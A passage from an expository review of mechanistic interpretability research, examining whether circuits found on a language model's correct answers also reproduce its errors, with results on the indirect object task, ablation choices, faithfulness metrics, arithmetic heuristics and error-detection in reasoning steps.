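P(*right object*, noise with state restored) − P(*right object*, noise).

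If the model initially gave the right object a probability of only 1 per cent, the noise could lower that probability by at most one percentage point, leaving almost nothing to restore.

However, the calculation only needs an answer that the model gives with reasonable confidence, whether or not it is true. If GPT-2 XL had put the Space Needle in Portland, a researcher could add noise to the name and see which states, when restored, bring "Portland" back. This would show where the wrong city came from, though not how the model recalls the right one.

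Correctness is also an imperfect sign that the computation took place. The greater-than circuit ran on prompts that the model got wrong, and a model can also answer correctly by guessing. Gemma-2 2B scored 79 per cent on the benchmark's easier science questions, which have four options each. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, it would know 72 per cent and guess another 7 per cent correctly. About one in eleven of its correct answers would then be a guess. Requiring the model to also answer an altered version of the question correctly removes some of these lucky guesses.

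Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi chose the indirect object task partly because GPT-2 small gets some prompts right and some wrong. Researchers can therefore study failure on a familiar task, as long as the model makes enough errors to analyse.

### Other models and other outcomes

When interpretability researchers ask whether a finding generalises, they often mean to other models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways in which a mechanism in one model might correspond to a mechanism in another:

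- it performs the same function
- it appears at a similar point in training
- it sits in a similar layer
- it interacts with other components in a similar way
- it occupies a similar region of the space of model weights.

He tested some of these on attention heads that attend to the previous token, using four sizes of model with nine random starting points each. The heads tended to appear after about 1,000 training steps, but their position varied more. The results for factual recall are less encouraging. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) reports that early multi-layer perceptrons are key to recall in GPT models, but attention matters more in Qwen models.

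Generalising from correct answers to errors within one model is a separate problem from generalising across models. Trott mentions in a footnote that particular prompts could be a further source of variation, but his five correspondences concern models. A finding can hold across several models without having been tested on errors. Meng and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-J and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, but they again dropped the prompts where the larger model would have given a different answer, so their results don't cover errors.

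### Stating what a result covers

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) says researchers should state their estimand (the exact quantity that would answer their question), the class of interventions their claim covers, and the rival explanations their evidence cannot distinguish. For example, if replacing a layer's activity makes a model refuse, this shows an effect under the conditions tested, but not that the researcher has found the only refusal mechanism or that the result holds for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals).

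In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supports. They attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

Stating the estimand would make an outcome filter visible. If a model answers a share *a* of prompts correctly, the average effect of an ablation is

*a* × (average effect on correct answers) + (1 − *a*) × (average effect on errors).

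A study that keeps only correct answers estimates the first of these averages. The head in the earlier example looked useful but lowered overall accuracy. In that example, *a* was 0.9 and the two effects of ablation were −3.3 and +60 percentage points, so the first average has the opposite sign from the overall effect. Meng and colleagues would be estimating the average effect of restoring a state on facts that GPT-2 XL already completes correctly.

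Joshi and colleagues also say that claims about what a model would have done on the same prompt under a different intervention are largely unverifiable. That seems too strong, since researchers can rerun the prompt with that intervention once they have specified what else to hold fixed.

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked for sections that set out the assumptions behind causal claims. They found none in 10 papers they had picked deliberately, and two people who checked 30 papers found none either. Lin and Liu propose that researchers list their assumptions, test at least one, and explain how their conclusions would change if it failed. For a study that keeps only correct answers, an obvious assumption to test is that a component has the same effect on the prompts the researchers dropped. The researchers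 usually have those prompts already, because they had to run the model on them to find out which to drop.

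## Do published circuits reproduce a model's errors?

If a circuit explains how a model does a task, it should reproduce the model's wrong answers as well as its right ones. Zhang and colleagues tested this on circuits found by hand and circuits found by search programs. On the indirect object task, circuits that matched nearly all of the model's correct answers failed to reproduce most of its errors.

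### Two kinds of agreement

For each prompt, let *y* be the right answer, *m* the model's choice, and *c* the circuit's choice when everything outside it is ablated. Then

correct agreement = P(*c* = *m*, given that *m* = *y*)

error agreement = P(*c* = *m*, given that *m* ≠ *y*)

gap = correct agreement − error agreement.

Error agreement requires the circuit to give the same wrong answer as the model. If the right answer is A, the model chooses B and the circuit chooses C, the circuit has not reproduced the error. A circuit that always gave the right answer would have a correct agreement of 100 per cent and an error agreement of zero.

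Zhang and colleagues always selected answers from a fixed list of single tokens, such as the two names in the sentence or the letters of a multiple-choice question. So their results don't cover longer answers, or the errors GPT-2 small makes when it writes freely and continues with "the" or "his" instead of a name.

### Four circuits for one task

GPT-2 small gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 884 of 100,000 test prompts. Zhang and colleagues ran each circuit on all 884 and on 10,000 of the prompts the model got right.

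One circuit was the 26-head circuit from Wang and colleagues, and three programs found the others. ACDC goes through the model's connections one by one and removes those that barely affect the output. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, which is faster than testing each one. Edge Pruning learns which connections it can switch off. All three searched for circuits that matched the model's probabilities for every possible next token, whether or not the model was right, so their objective did not favour correct answers.

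The table gives results under mean ablation, which replaces the activity outside the circuit with its average over similar prompts. The last column instead uses resample ablation, which takes the replacement from one other prompt.

| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Error agreement, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built by hand | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 40.6% |
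| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 24.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 51.4% |
| Edge Pruning | 256 to 268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 17.6% |

The faithfulness score compares the circuit's average score gap between the two names with the model's, after subtracting the gap that remains when everything is ablated. A score of 1 is a perfect match. The hand-built circuit has an excellent score, but it gave the right name on 84.8 per cent of the prompts where the model gave the wrong one. Choosing between the two names at random would have reproduced about half of the errors.

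Overall agreement hides this because errors are so rare. If *e* is the model's error rate, overall agreement is

(1 − *e*) × correct agreement + *e* × error agreement.

When the model's error rate *e* is 0.884 per cent, the hand-built circuit gives the same answer as the model on 98.8 per cent of all prompts. Always naming the right person would match the model slightly more often, on 99.1 per cent of prompts, but would explain nothing about the model.

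Resampling reproduced more of the model's errors, but the hand-built circuit's agreement with the model's correct answers also fell, to 91.2 per cent. A circuit that makes more mistakes will share more of the model's mistakes by chance. Zhang and colleagues also trained replacement values to bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's. With these, the hand-built circuit reproduced only 10.0 per cent of errors. EAP-IG did best under every kind of ablation, but its circuit contains a fifth of the model's connections.

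### Rare errors and close calls

A shortage of errors in the search data cannot fully explain why the search programs miss them. On the indirect object task, only 135 of the 13,000 prompts in the search data produced errors, so Zhang and colleagues turned to harder tasks from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. Gemma-2 2B got 430 of 1,119 difficult science questions wrong, or 38.4 per cent. A circuit with about 1 per cent of the model's connections gave the same answer as the model on 80.3 per cent of the questions the model got right, but on only 54.4 per cent of those it got wrong.

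Giving errors more weight produced circuits that reproduced more of the model's errors but fewer of its correct answers. When Zhang and colleagues made errors count for half of ACDC's search objective on the indirect object task, error agreement rose from 9.3 to 37.0 per cent and correct agreement fell from 98.7 to 91.0 per cent. On 10,000 ordinary prompts, of which the model gets about 88 wrong, that would mean reproducing about 24 more errors and losing about 760 correct answers. Searching on 500 errors and 500 correct answers gave similar results, with error agreement of 44.2 per cent and correct agreement of 91.4 per cent.

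Another possibility is that errors tend to occur when the model prefers one answer by only a small margin. When the margin is small, even a slight disturbance from the ablation can reverse the model's choice, whether it was right or wrong. To check this, Zhang and colleagues paired each error with a correct answer whose margin was within 0.1 of the error's.

Differences in margin explained much of the gap between agreement on correct answers and agreement on errors for some of the science questions. On the difficult ones, a circuit with 2 per cent of Llama-3.1 8B's connections agreed with the full model on 80.0 per cent of its correct answers and 54.9 per cent of its errors. When the correct answers were limited to those with margins matching the errors, agreement on them fell to 46.7 per cent. For Gemma on easier questions, gaps of 15 to 21 percentage points remained after matching at three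 circuit sizes.

On the indirect object task, differences in margin explained little of why the hand-built circuit reproduced correct answers better than errors. Zhang and colleagues paired 805 of the 884 errors with correct answers of comparable margin. On these pairs, the circuit reproduced 94.9 per cent of the correct answers and 14.8 per cent of the errors. It tends to favour the right name even when the model prefers the wrong one at least as strongly as it prefers the right one elsewhere. Pairing can also leave out the errors a researcher most wants to understand. In subtraction, only 20 of Llama's 56 errors could be paired.

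### A circuit that did better on errors

Not every circuit favours correct answers. In the docstring task, a small four-layer model reads the first line of a Python function, which lists its arguments, and the start of a description that covers them in order. The model has to name the next argument. Choosing from 14 candidates, it gets 35 per cent of prompts wrong.

Under mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit with 500 connections reproduced 69.4 per cent of the errors and 65.6 per cent of the correct answers. The gap was larger among pairs with matching margins. A circuit that Heimersheim and Janiak built by hand reproduced 35.8 per cent of the errors and 77.1 per cent of the correct answers. The hand-built circuit had an almost perfect faithfulness score of 1.017, compared with 0.651 for the EAP-IG circuit, so a researcher choosing by faithfulness would have picked the circuit that reproduced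 about half as many errors.

The EAP-IG circuit's advantage depended on the ablation. With resampling, it reproduced errors and correct answers equally often, but with trained replacement values it reproduced correct answers 30 percentage points more often than errors. The size of this gap can also be misleading. For the hand-built circuit, switching from averages to resampling reduced the gap from 41.3 to 8.2 points, mainly because agreement on correct answers fell to 47.2 per cent. Studies should therefore report agreement on correct answers and on errors, as well as the gap.

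### Adding the missing heads

To find out what the hand-built indirect object circuit lacked, Zhang and colleagues enlarged it:

1. They listed 3,574 possible additions. Each was one attention head at one position in the prompt, such as the final token or the first mention of the giver.
2. They used gradients to estimate which additions would reproduce more errors without disturbing correct answers.
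3. They added the most promising ones singly, in pairs and in larger groups, and ran each enlarged circuit on 42,584 prompts.
4. They kept the version with the best score, and repeated the process.
5. On a separate set of prompts, they removed additions that contributed little, which left 63.

The score in the fourth step was

error agreement − 8 × (loss of correct agreement beyond 0.5 percentage points) − a small charge for size.

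On 26,000 new prompts, including 225 that the model got wrong, enlarging the circuit raised its agreement with the model's errors from 14.2 to 75.1 per cent and lowered its agreement with the model's correct answers from 99.34 to 98.93 per cent. The enlarged circuit reproduced 137 more errors and 106 fewer correct answers. On a further 5,200 prompts, agreement on correct answers fell by 0.85 percentage points, more than the intended limit of half a point.

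The circuit might have improved only because it was larger, or because the additions made it choose the giver more often. Zhang and colleagues tested both possibilities. Random additions with the same structure gave error agreements between 17.3 and 41.3 per cent, with a median of 29.3. So adding heads almost at random can double the number of errors reproduced, but choosing them carefully reproduces far more. Adding a constant to the giver's score, set to reduce correct agreement by the same amount, reproduced only 20.4 per cent of the errors.

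A simple correction worked better on the difficult science questions. Zhang and colleagues added a fixed amount to each answer letter's score in a circuit for Qwen-2.5 0.5B. Error agreement rose from 38.5 to 62.8 per cent, and correct agreement rose from 59.3 to 70.3 per cent. The circuit's low agreement with the model may have been partly due to a general bias towards some letters, though the correction doesn't show what caused that bias.

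The improved indirect object circuit is also more than three times the size of the original, adding about 61 head outputs per prompt to the original 26. An explanation of most of the model's errors may be much longer than one of its successes.

### Two routes to the wrong name

The 137 newly reproduced errors are the ones Zhang and colleagues traced. In one, the model continues the prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" with "Courtney".

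An attention head compares a query, computed at its own position, with a key at each earlier position, and attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query. In the Courtney example, the restored heads carry information about the object, the bone. This changes the information the S-Inhibition Heads receive about the repeated name, which in turn changes the queries of the Name Mover Heads. The Name Mover Heads then attend more to Courtney and copy her name.

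This altered signal produced 120 of the 137 errors by itself. Replacing the object's information with that from "snack" corrected 107 errors, but 68 of those corrections disappeared when Zhang and colleagues held the S-Inhibition Heads' output fixed. The other 39 must have worked through another route. The researchers also don't know which property of the object matters.

In the other route, five heads in the model's first layer change the keys by altering the representation of the right name before any later head attends to it. In one example, the Name Movers then attended less to "Katie", the right answer, while the Negative Name Movers, which lower the score of whatever they attend to, attended to it more. The model answered "Vanessa". Copying only the altered keys at the right name's position into the original circuit produced 35 of the 137 errors, while copying the keys at other positions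 produced none.

Both routes fit the bad-input relation, because the Name Movers respond in their usual way to misleading queries or keys. The Katie example also involves some outweighing, since the Negative Name Movers push harder against the right name, but they do so in response to the same altered key.

The two counts, 120 and 35, add up to 18 more than the 137 errors, so at least 18 errors can arise by either route alone. Correcting one route might leave such an error in place, and a researcher who tested only that route could wrongly conclude that the route played no part in the error.

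These experiments used the original and enlarged circuits, so the counts may differ in the full model, where every other head is active. Even the enlarged circuit did not reproduce another 56 of the 225 errors, which could have quite different causes. Zhang and colleagues traced errors in detail only for this task. The largest model in their other tests has 8 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

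### When ablation removes the source of confusion

A circuit can look better than the model because the ablation has made the circuit's task easier. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a clear case in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), when they repeated the recipient's name in the indirect object prompts. In one version they inserted "Mary was happy" between the two clauses about John and Mary, much as Wang and colleagues had done to provoke errors. Both names then occur twice, so a rule that removes repeated names would leave no answer.

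| Prompt | Model's score gap | Original circuit's score gap | Circuit / model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Recipient named twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Recipient named three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

Repeating the recipient's name lowered the model's confidence in the right name but hardly affected the circuit. In the published circuit, the heads that detect repetition receive input only from the second mention of the giver. The ablation cuts off their input from the second mention of the recipient, so the circuit always gets a signal to suppress the giver's name, which is always the wrong answer.

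In the full model, one S-Inhibition Head attended about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary". In the circuit, it attended to "John" more than twice as much as to "Mary". Restoring connections to the circuits made them worse at the task but closer to the model. When Nainani and colleagues restored ten connections from the repeated "Mary", the circuit's score gap fell from 2.722 to 1.621, compared with the model's 2.118. With three mentions of the recipient, restoring twenty connections lowered the gap from 3.174 to 0.974.

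All 26 heads remained in use on the altered prompts, but the original circuit lacked some of their inputs, much as in the errors that Zhang and colleagues traced. Nainani and colleagues averaged over 200 prompts of each kind and did not count individual errors, so their experiment doesn't show how many errors the extra connections would reproduce. The missing inputs are still a likely reason why the hand-built circuit was right so often when the model was wrong.

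The order of the names also affected the model's score gap, which was 2.829 when the recipient came first and 1.199 when the giver did. An early head tends to attend to whichever name comes first, and the later heads depend on it. Researchers who averaged over both orders would miss one of the better predictors of the model's performance.

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have since argued, in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, that this kind of distortion affects the evaluation of circuits more generally. They took circuits that four search programs had found for four tasks, and compared pairs of the same size to see whether the one with the higher faithfulness score also gave the model's answer more often on new prompts. In 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs, it gave the model's answer less often. They also chose 100 cases where the wrong ranking had persisted, and restoring selected signals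 from the full model reversed it in 96. Because they chose the cases, that figure is not an estimate for wrong rankings in general.

"Worse" here means worse under resample ablation, so the standard of comparison may itself be distorted. The test is also weak evidence about errors on the indirect object task. Geng and colleagues count a reproduced mistake as a success, but they used only 100 test prompts per task, and GPT-2 small would get about one of those wrong. The published circuit's score of 99.00 per cent is therefore compatible with reproducing all of the model's errors or none.

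### How the choice of test changes the score

Geng and colleagues' figure of 99 per cent is also hard to reconcile with Zhang and colleagues' results for the same published circuit, which imply an overall agreement of about 91 per cent under resampling. One difference is that Geng and colleagues kept only particular connections between heads, whereas Zhang and colleagues kept whole heads.

The choice of ablation method can greatly change a circuit's measured faithfulness. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same method. They then tested the indirect object circuit in several ways. Ablating individual connections gave higher faithfulness than ablating whole heads. Resampling gave lower scores than using averages, and ablating heads at every position in the prompt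 also lowered the score. Averaging over a larger set of sentences raised it. The version closest to what Wang and colleagues had claimed, with particular connections at particular positions, had a median faithfulness well above 100 per cent.

Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task a circuit must perform. Suppose the correct next word in every test sentence is a name. Replacing a head's output with its average over these sentences keeps the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Replacing the output with zeros removes that information, so the circuit must supply it as well. Both tests are valid, but they require different circuits. Error agreement also depends on the ablation, so a circuit's agreement figure means little unless the ablation is reported with it.

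They also found that faithfulness scores varied enormously between prompts, with some in the tens of thousands of per cent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, think these extreme scores are mostly harmless. The usual score divides the change that the key information makes to the circuit's output by the change it makes to the model's. If the model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.06, the score is 600 per cent, although the two changes differ by only 0.05. If the changes are 0.80 and 0.60, the score looks much better, at 75 per cent, although the difference is four times as large. On the prompts that Wu and colleagues studied, the worst scores usually occurred where the model's output changed very little, and the differences between circuit and model tended to be smaller there.

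Averages over many prompts can have the same problem. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery* (2026), a study of how circuits vary between versions of a task, reports one version where the denominator was nearly zero. Redrawing the test prompts alone could then change the same circuit's estimated faithfulness by about 122 percentage points.

Error agreement involves no such division, so this defence does not explain the hand-built circuit's gap. Tiny differences can still reverse a close choice, but the results for matched margins show that close choices account for little of that gap.

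### Looking for the worst cases

A researcher can search for the prompts on which a circuit matches the model worst, instead of averaging over prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) tested three published circuits this way. It paired each of 1,000 prompts with each of 1,000 replacement prompts for the ablation, and measured the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's outputs for all million pairs. KL divergence is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more.

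For the indirect object circuit, the average was 5.15 and the maximum was 14.64. The model gave the right name in all ten of the worst combinations, but the circuit's top prediction was "them" in eight. The circuit fails to explain these correct answers. Zhang and colleagues would not have detected this problem because they compared only the scores of the two names.

Many of the worst prompts involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect that heads outside the circuit become active when the object is romantic. The ten worst cases are weak evidence for this, since they contain only six different prompts, three of which are about basketballs. But the object, which has no role in the original account of the task, also played a part in many of the errors that Zhang and colleagues traced, and "the keys" accompanied most of the failures in Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's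 experiment.

The greater-than circuit matched the model much more closely. Even in its ten worst combinations, its first choice was the same as the model's. This doesn't show whether the circuit reproduces the model's errors on the standard prompts, because Hanna and colleagues found that the model's first choice on those prompts was always valid. Zhang and colleagues left the task out for this reason.

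It takes surprisingly few prompts to put a limit on how badly a circuit usually does. The chance that the largest divergence in a random sample of *n* prompts is at least as large as the true 95th percentile is

1 − 0.95ⁿ,

which reaches 95 per cent at *n* = 59. However, such a limit leaves out the worst 5 per cent of prompts, and GPT-2 small makes errors on less than 1 per cent. A circuit could pass the test and miss every one of them. To learn about errors, it is better to collect them deliberately than to hope that a random sample contains enough.

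### Circuits that change when the prompts change

The same search can also return different circuits, which makes it harder to say that "the" circuit misses an error. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on many individual prompts. A connection's effect typically varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size, and the quicker estimates that search programs use varied even more.

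Méloux and colleagues then repeatedly resampled the search prompts with replacement and ran the search on each new set. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number in either. The overlap averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 100 connections each with that overlap would share about 72. Changing the search settings could reduce the overlap with a typical circuit to less than 0.1. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 resampled data sets.

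This variation should especially affect rare errors. A random set of 1,000 indirect object prompts contains about nine errors, and another set will contain different ones, so a connection that matters only for certain errors could easily appear in one circuit and not in the next. Méloux and colleagues did not look at errors separately. Part of the variation also comes from the search method. Wu and colleagues' method, which estimates the importance of connections differently, found circuits that were at least as stable and often more so.

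Some of the variation seems to be real. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for different sentence templates, even when a person would consider the task the same. When the task was to choose a singular or plural verb, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the task can be phrased in endless ways. If so, a model could make its errors mainly on phrasings where it uses a circuit that nobody has studied.

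But circuits with different connections can still perform the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five models for a simple task, copying a token that had followed the same sequence earlier, and varied only how common the tokens were. Circuits for rare tokens contained more connections than those for common ones. However, the connections found only for one group of tokens also worked on the others, and in every model except the smallest, a shared core achieved at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. When Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to use two different rules, the same tests did detect the difference.

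The 63 additions to the indirect object circuit are not by themselves evidence that the model's errors have a separate mechanism. The traced signals are better evidence, and for most of the traced errors they lead back to the usual Name Movers. Bayat Makou and colleagues' exchange of circuits could test for a separate mechanism more widely. A researcher could extract one circuit from errors and another from correct answers with similar margins, then run each on the other's prompts. If both reproduced the model's choices equally well, a separate mechanism for errors would be unlikely, even if the circuits looked different.

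## Right and wrong answers compared in arithmetic and reasoning

When a circuit fails to reproduce a model's error, the account of how the model works is incomplete, but the failure alone doesn't show what is missing. Researchers can investigate more directly by comparing the model's internal activity on right and wrong answers in a task it sometimes gets wrong. Arithmetic is convenient for this because a simple program can check the answers and the problems are easy to make harder.

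### How a language model subtracts

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) searched for the circuit that Llama-3 8B, a language model from Meta, uses for arithmetic. They used 100 prompts for each of the four basic operations, and the model answered every prompt correctly. In the circuit they found, a few attention heads copy the two numbers and the operator to the end of the prompt. The multi-layer perceptrons in the second half of the network then raise the score of the answer. A probe could not read the answer before about layer 16 of 32. The researchers found no procedure like the one most people learn for subtracting 68 from 226, which is to work column by column and borrow where necessary.

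Each neuron in a multi-layer perceptron becomes active on certain inputs and then changes the scores of certain tokens. For each operation, Nikankin and colleagues examined the 3,200 neurons with the largest effects and matched 91 per cent of them to simple rules. One neuron is highly active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond to a particular last digit, a particular remainder after division, or two equal numbers.

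Three such rules would be enough to pick out the answer to 226 − 68:

- The rule for results between 150 and 180 supports 31 whole numbers.
- A rule for results ending in 8 supports only three of these: 158, 168 and 178.
- A rule for results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 supports 158 but not 168 or 178.

The first rule comes from a real neuron, and the other two are invented examples of types the researchers found. No single rule gives the answer, but 158 is the only number in the range that all three support. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics".

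Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems that rule covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent. The model still got most of these problems right, partly because other rules also supported the answer.

### Why the sum goes wrong

Nikankin and colleagues considered two reasons why the rules might fail on a problem. Too few might apply, or enough might apply but give the right answer too little support. They compared 50 random problems that Llama-3 8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The problems it got wrong had more neurons with applicable rules, which counts against the first reason.

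To test the second, they calculated the total support for the right answer,

sum over neurons of (*activity* × *support for the right answer per unit of activity*).

This total was slightly higher on the problems the model got right. They conclude that the model fails mainly because its neurons promote the right answer too weakly. If so, the mechanism they found on correct answers also helps explain the errors.

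However, the evidence for this is fairly thin. The difference was small, and nobody strengthened the weak neurons to see whether the model would then answer correctly. The two groups were also not matched by operation or by the size of the numbers. If most of the errors were multiplications, the comparison would partly be between multiplication and the other operations.

The researchers also measured only the support for the right answer, but the model's choice depends on how that compares with the support for other numbers. Suppose the right answer is 158, and its score from the neurons falls from 10 on one prompt to 9.8 on another, while the score for 168 rises from 9 to 10. Support for 158 has fallen by only 2 per cent, but the model now answers 168, mostly because support for 168 has risen. This could also explain why more rules apply to the problems the model gets wrong, since some of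 those rules may support other answers.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked for the intermediate values of a sum in two much larger models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. A typical question asks for the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon (74 + 6 = 80). The models had to answer without written reasoning, but the researchers put ten dots between the question and the answer. Such filler gives a model extra positions at which to compute, and can slightly improve its accuracy on this task.

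The researchers read the activity at the dots with the logit lens, which treats the model's state at an intermediate layer as if it were the final state and lists the tokens it would make most likely. They combined the readings from the later layers and ranked the numbers that appeared. The table shows how often the two numbers to be added (the operands) and their correct sum were among the top-ranked numbers.

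| | DeepSeek V3, right | DeepSeek V3, wrong | Kimi K2, right | Kimi K2, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 244 | 756 | 330 | 670 |
| Both operands in the top 2 | 34.0% | 55.4% | 72.4% | 81.8% |
| Correct sum in the top 2 | 21.7% | 2.0% | 11.2% | 0.7% |
| Correct sum in the top 10 | 54.1% | 15.3% | 46.4% | 14.0% |

In DeepSeek V3, the correct sum reached the top two 11 times as often when the model answered correctly as when it answered wrongly. In Kimi K2, it did so 16 times as often. Brauer and colleagues conclude that when the models answer wrongly, they have usually retrieved the two facts but failed to add them.

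The readings are good evidence that the models had retrieved both facts on many of the questions they got wrong, but weaker evidence that they failed to add. When a model answers correctly, the correct sum is also the number it is about to give, so we would expect to find it in the late layers. If it answers 82 instead of 80, though, it may have added the operands and got 82. Brauer and colleagues searched for the correct sum, but to rule this out they would also need to search for the model's wrong total.

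The higher figures for the operands on wrong answers may not mean much either. When the sum is one of the top two numbers, at least one operand must rank lower. In DeepSeek V3, the sum was in the top two 19.7 percentage points more often on right answers than on wrong ones, and both operands were there 21.4 points less often. In Kimi K2, the differences were 10.5 and 9.4 points. The sum displacing an operand could therefore explain nearly all of the difference in the operand figures. The ratios for the sum also depend on the cut-off, and fall to between three and four when the top ten numbers are counted instead of the top two.

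Brauer and colleagues did test the operands causally, but on right answers. They used 50 dots this time and took 405 pairs of questions that DeepSeek V3 answered correctly and that differed only in the first element. When they copied the model's stored activity at the filler positions from the first question of a pair into its run on the second, the model became more likely to give the first question's answer. The 12 filler positions, out of 53, where the first operand was most readable produced 93 per cent of the effect. So when the model is right, it uses the values that the researchers can read. The equivalent experiment on wrong answers would copy activity from a right answer with the same sum.

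Some errors on other tasks seem to start earlier. On questions about the last letter of a capital city's name, the name was readable less often when the answer was wrong than when it was right (47.9 against 58.3 per cent in DeepSeek V3), which suggests that the model sometimes failed to recall the city.

### Why a model accepts a wrong sum

A model that can add correctly may still fail to notice someone else's mistake. In *The Validation Gap*, Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied this in four small models. In each prompt, they gave the model a simple word problem and a worked solution, such as "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 13 apples", and asked whether the reasoning was valid.

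The researchers introduced an error by changing the result of the equation, the final answer, or both. They paired each faulty solution with a correct one, and counted a pair as right only if the model judged both solutions correctly. Random guessing would succeed on about a quarter of the pairs. They used eight templates, with 5,000 pairs per template to measure accuracy on single errors and 1,000 for solutions with the same wrong number in both places.

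| Model | Error in the equation only | Same error in both places | Layers with comparison heads | Layer used to supply the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 60.5% | 12.4% | 12–13 of 28 | 22 |
| Qwen-2.5-Math 1.5B | 99.0% | 3.4% | 13 of 28 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 87.7% | 12.3% | 4–10 of 28 | 16 |
| Phi-3-Mini 3.8B | 89.5% | 41.0% | 10–16 of 32 | 24 |

All four models could do the sums, since they gave the right result every time the researchers cut the prompt off after "5 + 8 =".

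The circuits for checking solutions contain attention heads, which Bertolazzi and colleagues call consistency heads, that compare the equation's result with the final answer. In Qwen-2.5, which handles numbers one digit at a time, such a head attends strongly from a digit of the answer to the corresponding digit of the result when the two match. The model can detect an error when a solution gives 16 in one place and 13 in the other, because the second digits differ, but it usually accepts a solution that gives 16 in both places.

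The researchers found these circuits using only pairs that the models judged correctly. On those pairs, comparing the two numbers gives the same verdict as redoing the sum, so the verdicts alone couldn't show which method the models used. The researchers inspected the heads and predicted that the models would miss an error that appeared twice. They then confirmed this failure, which did not occur in the correct answers they had used to find the mechanism.

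The order of the layers helps to explain why the models do not use their own result. The comparison happens mostly in the early and middle layers, but the correct sum generally becomes readable only later. Information moves from earlier layers to later ones, so a sum that forms in layer 22 cannot reach a comparison in layer 12. It can reach the earlier layers only if the model writes it down, because written tokens pass through the network again from the first layer. In these prompts, the wrong number is already written where the right one should be.

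Differences between the models give mixed support for this explanation. Phi-3-Mini caught the most repeated errors, and a probe could already read the sum fairly well from that model's middle layers. But a probe also had some success reading the sum from the middle layers of Qwen-2.5-Math, which caught the fewest.

Bertolazzi and colleagues tried two repairs. In the first, they took the attention patterns of a few consistency heads from a prompt with a single error, amplified them roughly threefold, and patched them into a prompt with the repeated error. The models then detected many more of the errors, while patching randomly chosen heads had much less effect. In the second, they added Qwen-2.5's state in layer 22, where the sum is readable, to layer 1. Accuracy on repeated errors rose by around 81 per cent (presumably percentage points, since they describe the gap as effectively closed),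 and accuracy on single errors did not fall much. This repair helped Llama-3.2 less.

The second repair is more informative because it supplies the information that the check seems to lack, whereas the amplified attention patterns could simply have pushed the model towards answering "invalid". Bertolazzi and colleagues describe applying this patch to the faulty solutions, so a stricter test would also apply it to correct solutions to see whether the model still accepts them. Both experiments used additions of two single-digit numbers.

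### Fingerprints of a wrong step

These comparisons each concern one kind of sum or check. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for signs of error in longer written solutions, where a model works through a problem in steps. They tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on logical expressions made of "true" and "false", arithmetic expressions, and school-level word problems from the GSM8K dataset.

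Their method turns each step into a list of numbers, which they call a structural fingerprint:

1. They replace the model's multi-layer perceptrons with transcoders, networks that imitate them using more readable features.
2. They build an attribution graph for each step.
3. They keep the parts of the graph that account for most of the influence, and calculate summary statistics. These include the number of features, how active they are, which layers they are in, how densely they connect, and how confident the model is in its next token.
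4. They train a classifier to predict from these statistics whether the step is right.

Zhao and colleagues did not match right steps with wrong ones. Wrong steps made up only 0.2 per cent of 126,624 logical steps, 1.2 per cent of 155,434 arithmetic steps and 6.6 per cent of 8,737 steps on word problems. The researchers dropped everything after the first mistake in a solution, because a later step can be correct in itself but use a wrong number from an earlier one.

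The table gives the classifier's AUC (guessing would score 0.5). Its last row gives the best result from ten simpler methods, including probes and measures of the model's confidence.

| Classifier trained on | Logic | Arithmetic | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
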